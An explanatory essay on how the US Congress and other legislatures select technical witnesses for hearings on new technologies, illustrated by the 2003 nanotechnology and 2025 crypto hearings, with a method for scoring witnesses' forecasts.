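# How legislatures chose technical witnesses on emerging technologies, and whether their forecasts held up

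## What does a technical witness do at a legislative hearing?

Legislatures make laws about technologies that most of their members have never studied. One of the main ways legislators learn about these technologies is through committee hearings, which are normally open to the public. At a hearing, a small group of legislators listens to invited people and then questions them. A technical witness is someone a committee invites because they know how a technology works or what it does. Their employer doesn't matter, so a university chemist and the chief executive of a software firm can both be technical witnesses.

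Technical witnesses often make forecasts, since legislators want some idea of what a technology will do before they fund it, restrict it or leave it alone. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology, social media and cryptocurrency all came before legislators while they were fairly new, and enough time has passed to compare many of the witnesses' forecasts with events. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is the current case, and many forecasts about it cannot be checked yet. Most of the evidence comes from the United States Congress, because its transcripts and witness data are the fullest. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Other legislatures are relevant where their practice or record differs.

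### Committees and their hearings

A committee is a group of legislators responsible for a subject, such as science, banking or agriculture. Its members review bills in that area, vote on amendments in a session called a markup, and decide whether to send each bill to the full chamber. The chair comes from the majority party and has wide latitude over how a hearing runs. The minority's senior member on the committee is called the ranking member. Outside witnesses speak only to committees, never on the House or Senate floor. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Carr 2006) describes hearings as the main formal way committees gather information early in policymaking.

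*Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, distinguishes four types of hearing. At a legislative hearing, members gather information on the subject of one or more bills, including bills not yet introduced. At an oversight hearing, they review how executive agencies are carrying out existing law. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing, and their witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and on oath. Confirmation hearings, which only the Senate holds, consider the president's nominees. The types overlap, since an investigation may lead to a bill and senators may use a confirmation hearing to review an agency's performance. Testimony is not binding at any of these hearings, and members may draft a bill that disregards it or draft no bill at all.

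A technical witness's role depends a good deal on whether the hearing concerns a specific bill. Ban, Park and You, in *Hearings on the Hill*, call hearings on a specific bill "referral" hearings and exploratory ones, where members set out to learn about a subject, "nonreferral" hearings. They argue that a chair who has not yet taken a public position has nothing to defend, and so can accept an expert saying that the matter is complicated. Once a bill exists, members want to know whom it will affect, who will back it and whether it can pass, and the chair wants witnesses who will help it along. The witness lists fit this account, since researchers and agency officials make up a larger share of witnesses at exploratory hearings. But the presence of a bill is only an indirect sign of the chair's intentions, and it can mislead in a particular case.

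### One hearing, from invitation to printed record

A hearing can be hard to classify as either exploratory or tied to a bill, as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) shows. It is the printed record of the House Committee on Science's 9 April 2003 hearing on nanotechnology, the science of manipulating matter at the atomic and molecular level. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, opened by remarking how rarely Congress steps back to think about the consequences of technological change, which sounds exploratory. But he and another member, Mike Honda, had already introduced a nanotechnology research bill, H.R. 766. The hearing's charter, its official briefing paper, listed considering that bill as part of the purpose, and Boehlert announced a markup for 30 April and a probable floor vote the week after. This would be a bill hearing if hearings were sorted by whether a bill is attached,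 though someone who read only the questions would probably call it exploratory.

Staff begin preparing for a House hearing by sending the chair a memorandum, according to the checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a series of short guides to House practice. The memorandum covers the need for the hearing, its scope, possible witnesses and political considerations, including the hearing's "message". The public must have at least a week's notice. Nobody has a right to testify, and according to the guide on arranging witnesses, staff identify candidates and often interview them before the chair sends each witness a formal letter. The letter gives the subject, the date and the aspects of the issue the witness should address, and may set a limit on speaking time. Most people accept gladly because they see testifying as a chance to publicise their views.

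Four people testified in April 2003. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who ran a software company and wrote books on the future of machine intelligence. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, directed a federally funded centre that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner was a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted public understanding of nanotechnology.

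Each witness received separate questions in advance, which the charter lists. The charter also posed three general questions, one of which was "How is it possible to anticipate the consequences of technology development?" Only Kurzweil's and Colvin's lists repeated it. The committee asked Winner which factors influence the successful adoption of new technologies, and what researchers should ask during development to limit disruption. It asked Peterson about the state of commercial adoption, possible roadblocks and the supply of skilled workers. The choice of questions affects whether there are forecasts to check later, because a witness who answers only what the committee asked may never make one. Winner followed his list closely, using the committee's questions as headings in his written statement.

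The witness then submits that statement, usually 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to House testimony. This gives staff time to summarise it, draft questions based on it and make copies for the press. Under the House's "truth in testimony" rule, witnesses from outside government must also disclose recent federal grants and contracts. The 2003 record lists a financial disclosure for each of the four witnesses.

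Witnesses speak only briefly at the hearing. Boehlert told his witnesses that their full statements would go into the record and asked for summaries of "five or six or seven minutes". He added that it always boggled his mind to bring experts from afar and then say "Tell us everything we need to know in 300 seconds or less." Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath outside investigations.

Witnesses severely condense their written statements when they speak. In the online version of the record, Kurzweil's spoken remarks take up about three pages and his prepared statement about forty, and most of the reasoning behind his forecasts is in the prepared statement. The two versions of a witness's testimony may also disagree. Colvin said aloud that the founders of the Human Genome Project had committed at least three percent of their research budget to the project's social implications. In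 her written statement, she gave the figure as five percent in one place and mentioned a "three to five percent rule" in another. The discrepancy is small, but anyone who wants to hold a witness to a number has to read both versions.

The four testified as a panel, so all of them spoke before any member asked a question. House rules entitle every committee member to five minutes with each witness. Boehlert used his turn to ask all four for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology, and let them finish after the red light came on. They gave different answers, and their disagreement brought out points missing from their opening remarks. Winner objected to Kurzweil's comparison between computer viruses and self-replicating machines because the viruses stay inside computer systems. Colvin, pressed later on how small such machines could get, said extrapolation was "a little bit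 dangerous" because physical and chemical properties change at the nanoscale.

Members sometimes use their question time to make statements of their own. Joe Barton of Texas said he had no questions and had come to show support, then mentioned a nanotechnology centre at the University of Texas at Arlington that he had helped get grants for. In *C-QUERI*, a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) begin by observing that such questions also serve to advance partisan narratives and shape public perceptions. A witness's answer may therefore partly reflect what the questioner wanted on the record.

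The hearing ended after about two hours. Nick Smith, who was chairing by then, asked the witnesses to consider answering further questions in writing, including some that staff had wanted members to ask. Committees often print such answers, but the only appendix to this hearing's record is the text of H.R. 766. If staff did send questions, any replies were not printed.

House rules require a transcript to be verbatim or nearly so and let speakers correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors, so a witness cannot soften a prediction afterward. Transcribers can also make mistakes. Boehlert's prepared text predicted that nanotechnology would prove neither an "unalloyed boon" nor an unmitigated disaster, but the transcript of his speech says "unallied boom".

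### What testimony can do

Testimony can serve at least five purposes, and the 2003 hearing has examples of all of them, sometimes within a single paragraph.

A witness can report facts, some of which a staff member could verify the same afternoon. For example, Colvin told the committee that the Environmental Protection Agency was spending about $5 million a year on nanotechnology, and that it had set aside $500,000 for work on environmental impact only in the previous year.

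A witness can explain a mechanism. Colvin said very small particles deserve attention because finely divided solids reach parts of the body that larger pieces of the same material do not. A silver bracelet is harmless, for example, but swallowing enough nanoscale silver turns a person blue. The same access makes such particles useful in medicine. Laboratory work can test this kind of explanation before the technology spreads. But a witness who is right about the mechanism can still be wrong about the technology's future, which also depends on prices, laws and public taste.

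A forecast is a statement about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong. Kurzweil made one when he claimed that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and the date makes his claim easier to check. Winner, by contrast, said that he knew too little to judge how likely the various scenarios were, and doubted that anyone else knew enough. That may have been the soundest answer of the morning, but it contains no forecast to check against later events.

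Recommendations are harder to assess because they are neither true nor false. Colvin asked Congress to devote five percent of nanotechnology research money to social, ethical and environmental studies, Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens, and Peterson wanted unbiased physicists to review whether molecular manufacturing (building large objects atom by atom) was feasible. To judge such a proposal fairly, an observer would have to compare what happens if Congress takes the advice with what happens if it doesn't, but can see only one of those outcomes.

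Many recommendations also contain a forecast, usually a conditional one. Colvin warned that if researchers failed to answer the safety questions early, public acceptance could be in jeopardy and the whole industry derailed. If Congress pays for the research and the industry survives, a reader cannot tell whether the warning was correct and effective or there was never much danger. Because Colvin said only that the harm "could" happen, the warning would not be contradicted even if the questions went unanswered and the industry came to no harm.

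Finally, a witness can lend public support to a position that a legislator already holds. Colvin wrote that legislation such as H.R. 766 was central to avoiding a public backlash, and a chairman with a markup three weeks away can use such a statement whether or not it later proves true. Perna, Orosz and Kent (2019), in *The Role and Contribution of Academic Researchers in Congressional Hearings*, looked for this use of experts in 56 hearings on renewing the Higher Education Act, the main federal law on universities and student aid. They analysed legislators' exchanges with the 22 academics who testified at 19 of those hearings and found that legislators presented them both as independent experts and as experts who confirmed the legislators' own preferences. Because the study covers education, it is only indirect evidence about technology hearings, though the incentives look much the same.

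It is often impossible to tell from a transcript whether testimony informed a legislator's decision or was used to support one already made. Ban and colleagues quote Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thanked the witnesses at a September 2023 Senate hearing on artificial intelligence and said that he could go down his legislative framework and tie its proposals to specific comments by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and others who had testified. The comments may have shaped the proposals, or Blumenthal may have matched them to proposals he already had.

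Political scientists can roughly estimate how much of a witness's testimony is checkable. Ban and colleagues use the proportion of certain keywords in the testimony to estimate its "analytical" information, which they define as falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion, as opposed to anecdote and personal experience. The estimate doesn't measure accuracy, so a witness whose every forecast failed could score as high as one whose forecasts all came true. Measuring accuracy requires comparing each forecast with what happened.

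## Who decides which experts are heard, and whom do they choose?

In the United States Congress, the committee chair makes the final decision on who testifies. Staff find the names and other members of the majority may suggest some, but Ban and colleagues describe the chair as the gatekeeper. A committee can invite as many witnesses as it likes and doesn't have to balance them. According to the Congressional Research Service, House committees sometimes try to represent all reasonable points of view and sometimes invite only people who hold a particular one. The agency's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) gives much the same account of the Senate. Some committees have stricter rules. Under the Senate Finance Committee's rules, staff must try for a balance of views early in its hearings, and every member can choose witnesses.

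Committees also decide the order of speakers. Staff can schedule an academic after a lobbyist so that the academic can respond, or have a celebrity speak while the cameras are still running.

### The minority's day

The main check on the chair is the minority witness rule. If most of a committee's minority-party members ask before a hearing ends, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day. A joint committee on congressional reform recommended the rule in 1966. It thought both sides were normally heard, but wanted a safeguard for the infrequent cases when they were not. Congress adopted the rule in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, and the House added it to its rules in 1971. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

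Minority members rarely invoke the rule. Usually the two parties' staffs negotiate, and the majority invites one or more people whom the minority wants. The Congressional Research Service calls the House rule a "backstop" for when negotiation fails. Even when the minority invokes the rule, the chair picks the day and the room, and decides whether the witnesses appear together and whether they take an oath. The majority may call more witnesses of its own on another day, and the committee alone judges whether testimony is relevant. The committee has no duty to compel a minority witness who declines to come.

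The House Financial Services Committee went through this process in June 2025 over the CLARITY Act, a bill to divide oversight of cryptocurrency and other digital assets between two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The committee's chairman, French Hill, was one of the bill's sponsors. *American Innovation and the Future of Digital Assets* (2026) is the committee's printed record of both days.

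On 30 May the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee named four witnesses in a memorandum and promised more. Three worked in or for the digital asset industry: Elad Roisman, a former SEC commissioner who advised digital asset companies as a partner at a law firm; Vivek Raman, the founder of Etherealize; and Katherine Minarik, the chief legal officer of Uniswap Labs. The fourth, Rostin Behnam, was a former CFTC chairman with a fellowship at Georgetown University. Before the hearing on 4 June, the committee added Timothy Massad of Harvard, another former CFTC chairman. The first four welcomed the bill, with varying enthusiasm, and Massad criticised it. His was probably the one seat that the majority had conceded in the usual negotiation.

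The Democrats wanted more than one seat, so in a letter dated the same day, Waters, Velázquez and colleagues (2025) invoked the House rule and asked for a second panel that week, because the committee might mark up the bill the following Tuesday. All 24 Democrats on the committee signed the letter. They wanted testimony on the bill's effects on investors and national security, and on what they called President Trump's "crypto conflicts of interest and corruption".

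Hill scheduled the second panel for nine o'clock on Friday morning and presided over it. Maxine Waters, the ranking member, opened by explaining what a minority day was and said she hadn't expected the chairman to come. Hill argued in his opening statement that Democrats had already had plenty of chances to be heard, at four hearings and a roundtable in five months, and said that Waters had walked out of a joint hearing in May. He stopped Waters when her own four minutes ran out. She said his statement had looked longer than four minutes, and he replied, "that is because it was the truth."

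The day before the second panel, the House Financial Services Committee listed the witnesses as Carole House of the Atlantic Council, a think tank; Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University; Bartlett Naylor of Public Citizen; Amanda Fischer of Better Markets; and Massad again. None worked for a digital asset company. Raman and Minarik, on the first day, were interested witnesses, meaning people whose income, employer or research funding depends on what the legislature decides. But the second panel was not a neutral sample either, because Public Citizen and Better Markets are advocacy groups that campaign for stricter financial regulation.

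The two panels discussed the same subject two days apart, but Wednesday's transcript alone would suggest that experts mostly liked the bill, and Friday's that they mostly worried about the industry. This makes hearings a problematic record of what experts expected, because a transcript includes only the forecasts of people whom somebody on the committee wanted to hear. Massad testified on both days, which at least shows that a minority witness can get onto an ordinary panel. The markup was planned for the following Tuesday, so Friday's panel had little time to change anyone's mind.

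### Compelling witnesses, and asking who pays them

A committee can also subpoena someone to appear. House committees authorise subpoenas by a vote with a majority present, or delegate the power to the chair. Some Senate committees leave the decision to the chair and the ranking member together, some require a majority of the committee, and a few let the chair act alone in limited circumstances. The power rarely matters for technical witnesses, most of whom are glad to come. An official whom Congress compels to attend also still controls how much to share, as Ban, Park and You point out in *Bureaucrats in Congress*, a study of federal officials.

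Disclosure is the other protection, and it applies mainly in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the current "truth in testimony" rule. Witnesses must report federal grants and contracts, and now also payments from foreign governments, if they received the money in the past 36 months and it relates to the hearing's subject. They must also state whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The House added the fiduciary question in January 2021 (Responsible Statecraft, 2021).

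The rule covers government money and formal positions, but not a professor's research grants from companies or any witness's holdings of shares or cryptocurrency, an obvious gap for hearings on new technologies. Individual committees can ask for more, and the House Armed Services Committee does ask about money from defence contractors. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified there on a programme to develop swarms of autonomous drones, he disclosed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*.

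Witnesses can also avoid disclosing money that the rule does cover. The rule applies to money received by the witness or "by an entity represented by the witness", so an expert who testifies in a personal capacity need not report what their employer received. Responsible Statecraft counted 137 think-tank witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024, 90 of whom testified in a personal capacity. One crossed out her first answer, that she was representing her employer, and wrote that she represented only herself. A House Rules Committee spokesman told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that the duty to disclose depends on whether the committee's invitation asks the expert to appear as an individual.

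POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* also found no public form for about 77 percent of outside witnesses at the House Armed Services Committee from 2016 to 2018, compared with only about 10 percent at Foreign Affairs. Armed Services admitted that it had not posted every form it received. Both organisations campaign for more disclosure and studied foreign policy and defence, so their percentages may not apply to a science committee. But the loophole is in the rule itself, so it would work the same way in any House committee. The Senate has no equivalent rule.

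### Whom committees have invited since 1960

The best evidence of what committees usually do is the dataset that Ban and colleagues built from a commercial archive of congressional records. It covers 755,540 witness appearances at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. They were able to sort 732,021 of these into 18 types by the witness's employer or organisation. The ten largest types account for more than nine in ten witnesses.

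| Witness's affiliation | Share of classified witnesses, 1960–2018 (Ban and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Private citizens | 2.8% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |

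About one witness in twelve has been a researcher. Nearly twice as many have come from corporations and trade associations combined. The researchers' share has risen gradually over the decades, while the shares of membership associations and local governments have fallen.

These figures do not give the number of technical witnesses and are limited as evidence about expert advice, because the categories record who employs a person rather than what the person knows. An engineer and a lobbyist from Ford both count as "corporation", and a university's physicist and its historian both count as research. Ban and colleagues sensibly chose affiliation because a committee can see it when choosing witnesses, and because ideology and expertise are hard to measure for three quarters of a million people.

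The mix of witnesses varies considerably by committee. Federal officials dominate at House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, while business witnesses are relatively common at Agriculture, Banking, Energy and Commerce, and Small Business. A new technology has no committee of its own, so the kind of expert Congress hears depends partly on which committee claims jurisdiction over it.

The number of witnesses has also dropped steeply. It peaked in the House at 29,665 in the two-year Congress of 1977 to 1979, and in the Senate at 17,027 a few years earlier. By the end of the series, roughly a fifth as many people were testifying. The last two years of data are incomplete because some hearings had not yet been published, but the number had been falling since the 1980s. Ban and colleagues link the peak to a 1974 reform that increased the number of subcommittees, and part of the decline to a 1995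 reform that reduced it. They also suggest that witness numbers fell because party leaders took power from committee chairs and fundraising took up members' time. These explanations are plausible, but Ban and colleagues haven't tested them against each other. With fewer places available, each invitation excludes more people than it once did, though the advice isn't necessarily worse.

### Counting analytical words

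Ban and colleagues also asked whether different types of witness provide different information. They measured how "analytical" a witness's testimony was by the proportion of keywords in it, using transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 and a list of 134 keyword stems. They took some stems from statements in which members sought information and some from a general dictionary's lists of words about knowledge, cause, comparison and quantity, and added the rest themselves. The stems include "data", "estim", "risk" and "predict", along with the dollar and percent signs.

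Federal officials and researchers scored highest. Citizens without an organisation and representatives of religious bodies scored lowest. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use 32 more keywords than a private citizen.

To check the measure, two student assistants compared pairs of paragraphs and picked the more analytical one each time. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the keyword score. This is good enough for comparing large groups but leaves a lot of room for error with any one witness, as the paper's examples of extreme scores show. One of the highest-scoring remarks in the collection was a witness's unfinished question, "when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs", which makes no claim. One of the lowest-scoring was a story about a plumber who found a secret police site by following officers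 there, which is full of checkable facts.

Another top-scoring remark is a forecast: "It would increase confidence, lower expected tax rates, and lower real interest rates." The remark would score the same if the forecast proved wrong.

Ban and colleagues have since criticised the method themselves in *Bureaucrats in Congress*, noting that it gives every keyword equal weight, can't distinguish between two meanings of one word, and depends on a list that may be incomplete. They replaced it there with a statistical model trained on the judgments of many human readers.

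The findings can depend on the measure. In their 2024 book *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues report that testimony becomes more analytical when more members attend and speak, and less analytical when the committee is more polarised. In the regression they published earlier, the comparable effects on keyword share were too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between types of witness look more reliable. The book also includes a count of references to research at House hearings on climate change, and the types of witness that score high on analytical language cited more research.

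### What chairs want from witnesses

Ban and colleagues think that chairs seek analysis when their party has little to lose by it. They first test this by comparing exploratory hearings, which have a larger share of researchers and officials, with hearings on a specific bill. Ban, Park and You (2024), in *When Committees Seek Out Information for Policy Development*, a chapter of the book, report that labour unions, trade associations and membership associations make up a larger share of witnesses once there is a bill. A union can tell a chair more about who will back the bill than a researcher can. Hearings on bills also have more witnesses, of more types.

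Ban and colleagues found in the House data that corporations also make up a larger share of witnesses at exploratory hearings. Inviting a company is reasonable, because it may well know more about a new technology than anyone else does. But it also means that witnesses with a stake in the outcome are well represented when members know least and have not yet taken a position.

Among witnesses of the same type, those at bill hearings spoke somewhat less, but keywords made up a very slightly higher share of their testimony, by about one word in two thousand. That difference may be an artefact, since the keywords include "bill", "law" and "legisl". So if exploratory hearings are more analytical, it is because chairs invite different people to them. Judging by word counts, at least, a professor doesn't seem to become an advocate just because the hearing is about a bill.

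The second test concerns divided government, when the president's party does not hold the House majority. Federal officials work for the president, and a committee chair from the other party may not want to give them a platform. Under divided government, officials' share of witnesses at House legislative hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower, or 7.5 percent of their average share. Researchers' share was about two points higher, a large increase relative to their average of 9.3 percent, and the share of witnesses from within Congress was about one point higher. The drop in officials' share appeared mainly on subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses. This is good evidence for a political motive, because a general shortage of willing officials would have affected every subject.

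It may not be the only motive, however. *Bureaucrats in Congress* also finds that officials who testify under divided government provide less analytical information, whether they are political appointees or career civil servants, while the amount other witnesses provide does not change. A chair might therefore invite fewer officials because those from the other side have become less useful, or because the chair wants to deny the president a platform. Witness lists alone can't distinguish between these motives.

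The paper's third condition is the committee's own capacity to search for experts, which it tests using the 1995 closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. These results are averages from observed hearings, and neither bills nor presidents were assigned at random. The paper adjusts for committee and subject, but hearings with and without bills may differ in other ways that affect who testifies.

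### Are hearings staged?

Political scientists have long argued that hearings are mostly theatre. The classic source for this view is Ralph Huitt's 1954 study of the Senate banking committee's 1946 hearings on price control, which found that members left with the views they had brought, only more firmly held. The opposite view is that legislators know how little they know and use hearings to learn. Hearings early in the coronavirus outbreak support this second view. Ban and colleagues counted five congressional hearings that mentioned the virus in January 2020, thirty-nine in February, and over fifty in the first two weeks of March. At one of them, Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the health committee, said accurate information was his only goal and called four senior federal health officials to testify. Even so, he told the audience that he believed most Americans were at low risk, which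 proved wrong.

In *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, Park uses a model of incentives to predict when each kind of hearing will occur. A committee has two members, one from each party. A larger body, such as the full chamber, must choose between two policies without knowing which is right. The majority member invites two witnesses and the minority member invites one. Each witness is either an advocate, who always backs the inviting member's side, or a neutral expert, who is right 80 percent of the time. The chamber knows which witnesses are advocates and ignores them.

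The first neutral expert helps the chamber far more than the second or third. With no neutral expert, the chamber has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly, and one raises it to 80 percent. A second adds nothing, because the chamber has to guess when the two disagree. A third breaks ties and raises the chance to 89.6 percent.

Members also gain politically from each advocate they bring. Suppose both members agree and value the right policy at one point. They will choose only neutral experts if an advocate is worth less than about 0.05 points to them, and only advocates if an advocate is worth more than 0.3. Between those values, the model predicts one neutral expert among advocates. If the members want opposite policies as strongly as the model allows, both thresholds fall by half, and a panel made up entirely of advocates becomes more likely.

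Surprisingly, the minority member has a reason to bring a neutral expert when the chamber leans moderately toward the majority's policy, since an advocate would change no votes. Both members go back to posturing if the chamber leans so far that nothing could change its decision. Park tested the model on students in a laboratory and concludes that polarisation can make hearings less informative, although a moderate amount can encourage the minority to provide information.

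The model's weak point for new technologies is its assumption that everyone knows who the neutral experts are and how often they are right. No member of the House Science Committee knew this about Kurzweil or Colvin in 2003. If legislators can't tell a reliable forecaster from a confident advocate, even a sincere chair may choose poor witnesses, and good testimony may have no effect.

The evidence that politics shapes the choice of witnesses is strong. The June 2025 panels are one example, and the divided-government results show the same pattern across decades. The evidence that this makes hearings uninformative is much weaker. Chairs bring in more researchers when they have no bill to defend, and Park's arithmetic suggests that one good witness on an otherwise partisan panel can be worth having. These studies show whom committees invited and roughly what sort of language the witnesses used,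 but none observed what members learned.

### How other parliaments choose

In the British House of Commons, select committees, which examine the work of government departments, usually start an inquiry by publishing its terms and an open call for written evidence. Anyone may reply, and the committee normally publishes the submissions it accepts. It chooses most of its oral witnesses afterwards, drawing on names from its staff, its members and the submissions. An expert who wasn't invited to testify can therefore still put a forecast on the record. In Congress, an outsider generally needs a member's help to do this. Waters, for example, entered material from New York's attorney general and the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform into the record of the 2025 hearing.

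Select committees can also appoint specialist advisers, often academics, to work part time on an inquiry. They help staff to frame questions, suggest witnesses and make sense of technical evidence, which gives the committee some expertise of its own before it decides whom to hear. The committee has to choose its advisers too, and the public sees less of that choice than it does of the witnesses.

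Party control is looser as well. The parties divide the chairs roughly by their size in the Commons, so opposition members lead some committees, and since 2010 the whole Commons has elected most chairs by secret ballot. A chair who needs votes from both sides has less reason to run a one-sided panel. But the power to summon people is weaker in practice than a congressional subpoena. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee investigating disinformation, and in 2019 the Commons could do little more than admonish him.

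An open call does not produce a representative set of speakers. The political scientist Marc Geddes studied the people who gave oral evidence to Commons committees in 2013–14 and found that men far outnumbered women and that London was heavily overrepresented. Written evidence comes from people who know about an inquiry and have time to respond, which favours organisations with staff to do it. The British system probably broadens the evidence committees receive more than the range of witnesses they hear in person.

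Under the long-standing rules of procedure of Germany's Bundestag, a quarter of the members of the committee leading on a bill can require a public hearing with experts and interest groups. If the committee limits the number of speakers, the minority can name a share that matches its strength on the committee. German opposition parties therefore have a right to places on the main panel, while American ones must bargain for them or ask for a separate day. The drawback is that parties choose the experts, so a party with a quarter of the committee's seats can name a quarter of the experts regardless of how much specialists in the field agree.

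## How can a forecast made in testimony be scored?

Two people can read the same testimony, look up the same facts and still disagree about whether the witness was right, usually because the witness never said exactly what would happen or by when. Applying the same four steps to every forecast makes such disagreements easier to see and settle.

A scorer first extracts the claim from the transcript or written statement, keeping any "if" or "might" the witness included. The scorer then sets a date by which the claim should have come true and a test that would show whether it did. The time between the forecast and that date is the horizon. Next, the scorer classifies the claim by whether it concerns direction (what will happen), timing (when) or size (how much). One sentence can contain all three kinds of claim. Finally, the scorer compares the claim with events and gives it one of five verdicts.

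| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | Everything the witness committed to happened |
| Partly right | The direction was right but the date or size was clearly off, or only some parts of the forecast came true |
| Wrong | The main thing the witness predicted did not happen |
| Not yet due | The date has not arrived and the outcome is still open |
| Cannot be scored | The wording gives no test, a condition was never met, or the evidence does not exist |

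### Making a vague claim testable

Suppose a witness told a committee in 2000 that gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, "will transform medicine within a decade". The deadline is clearly the end of 2010, but "transform" is too vague to score. It could mean that doctors use the treatment routinely, that it cures one disease nobody could cure before, or that it changes what researchers work on.

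A testable version would be "By the end of 2010, doctors in the United States will be treating at least 100,000 patients a year with gene therapies that the Food and Drug Administration has approved." The direction claim is that doctors will use approved gene therapies, the timing claim is the 2010 deadline, and the size claim is at least 100,000 patients a year. If doctors were treating 20,000 patients a year by the deadline, the forecast would be partly right. If no therapy had been approved by then, it would be wrong, though a scorer who looked again after an approval in 2015 could change the verdict to partly right.

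The witness never said 100,000, and a scorer who chose 1,000 might reach the opposite verdict. So the scorer should first look for what the witness meant in the written statement and the answers to questions. If neither shows it, the scorer cannot score the size claim and can check only a minimal version, such as whether doctors were using any approved gene therapy by 2010. Writing down the test before looking up the outcome also helps, because the scorer may be tempted to choose a threshold that gives the expected answer.

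Forecast dates also need some tolerance. An event that happens after two years fulfills a forecast of "within ten years", which sets a deadline, but contradicts "in about ten years", which gives an estimate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) allowed an error of 30 percent of the horizon in either direction. By that rule, a ten-year estimate made in 2000 is right if the event happens between 2007 and 2013.

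### When a witness gives a probability

A verdict is a crude way to treat a forecast such as "there is an 80 percent chance". The usual measure for these is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If a witness gives an event an 80 percent chance and it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. If it does happen, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a witness can get 0.25 without knowing anything about the subject.

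An average score over many forecasts is more useful than a single score, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Suppose a witness makes ten forecasts at 80 percent and eight come true. The average score is 0.16. If the witness had claimed certainty each time, the same results would have given a worse score of 0.20. The measure therefore rewards people for stating their actual confidence, which is one reason researchers use it to compare experts with generalist forecasters.

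Witnesses seldom state probabilities, so for most testimony a scorer can only give a verdict, such as right or wrong. Verdicts don't distinguish confident witnesses from hesitant ones, and this is hard to avoid when the witness gave no number. A scorer could convert "likely" to 70 percent, but the resulting Brier score would depend partly on the scorer's choice of number.

### Conditions and warnings

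The forecast "If Congress passes this bill, investment will double" can be scored only if Congress passes the bill. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) removed such conditions. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well enough, they scored theỉ claim as a plain assertion that it would be. This produces more forecasts to score, but it treats cautious forecasters as confident. They noted that they had ignored one forecaster's long discussions of uncertainty and gave this as a reason not to compare the forecasters with each other, so a comparison of witnesses has to keep the conditions attached to their forecasts.

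Warnings like Colvin's about nanotechnology are harder to score, since a good one may prevent the harm it describes. Richard Rochberg, a graduate student consulting for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied what he called self-affecting predictions in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967). He gave three conditions: the act contains a prediction, people who could influence the outcome know about it, and they have a plausible way to change the outcome significantly. Testimony to a legislature will often meet all three.

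A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Rochberg imagined a president who predicts a sharp fall in the stock market. Some investors believe the president and sell, others sell because they expect the first group to, and prices fall. Similarly, a witness who tells a committee that a technology will flourish and asks for research money may help make the forecast true.

How to score a warning of the form "unless you act, this harm will follow" depends on whether anyone acted. If nobody did, the warning was right if the harm followed and wrong if it didn't. If the legislature or the industry acted and the harm never came, the warning usually cannot be scored, although a country that did not act may offer a rough comparison. If people took the advice and the harm came anyway, the warning was not tested, but any promise that the advice would work was wrong.

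A witness whose predicted disaster did not happen needs some evidence that a specific action prevented it before the warning can be said to have worked. Rochberg's definition requires only that a prediction might affect the outcome, with no evidence that it did. He also cited a review of research on election polls and early broadcasts of results, which found no evidence of large net effects on who won.

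### Moving dates and famous mistakes

A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, so counting it when it comes true would make witnesses look more accurate than they are. It cannot be scored unless the context supplies a date. A date that keeps moving causes a similar problem. The economist Paul Samuelson's textbook carried a 1961 forecast of when the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. According to *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), later editions repeated the analysis with later dates, and by 1980 the range was 2002 to 2012. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Each version should be scored separately, because otherwise a forecaster could avoid a miss by moving the date.

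A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. It is still marked "right", because the verdict applies to the claim, but the reasoning deserves a separate note. If a witness predicted that fraud would cause a market crash, but rising interest rates caused it instead, legislators have little reason to trust the witness's next prediction, and the first one might have led them to pass the wrong law.

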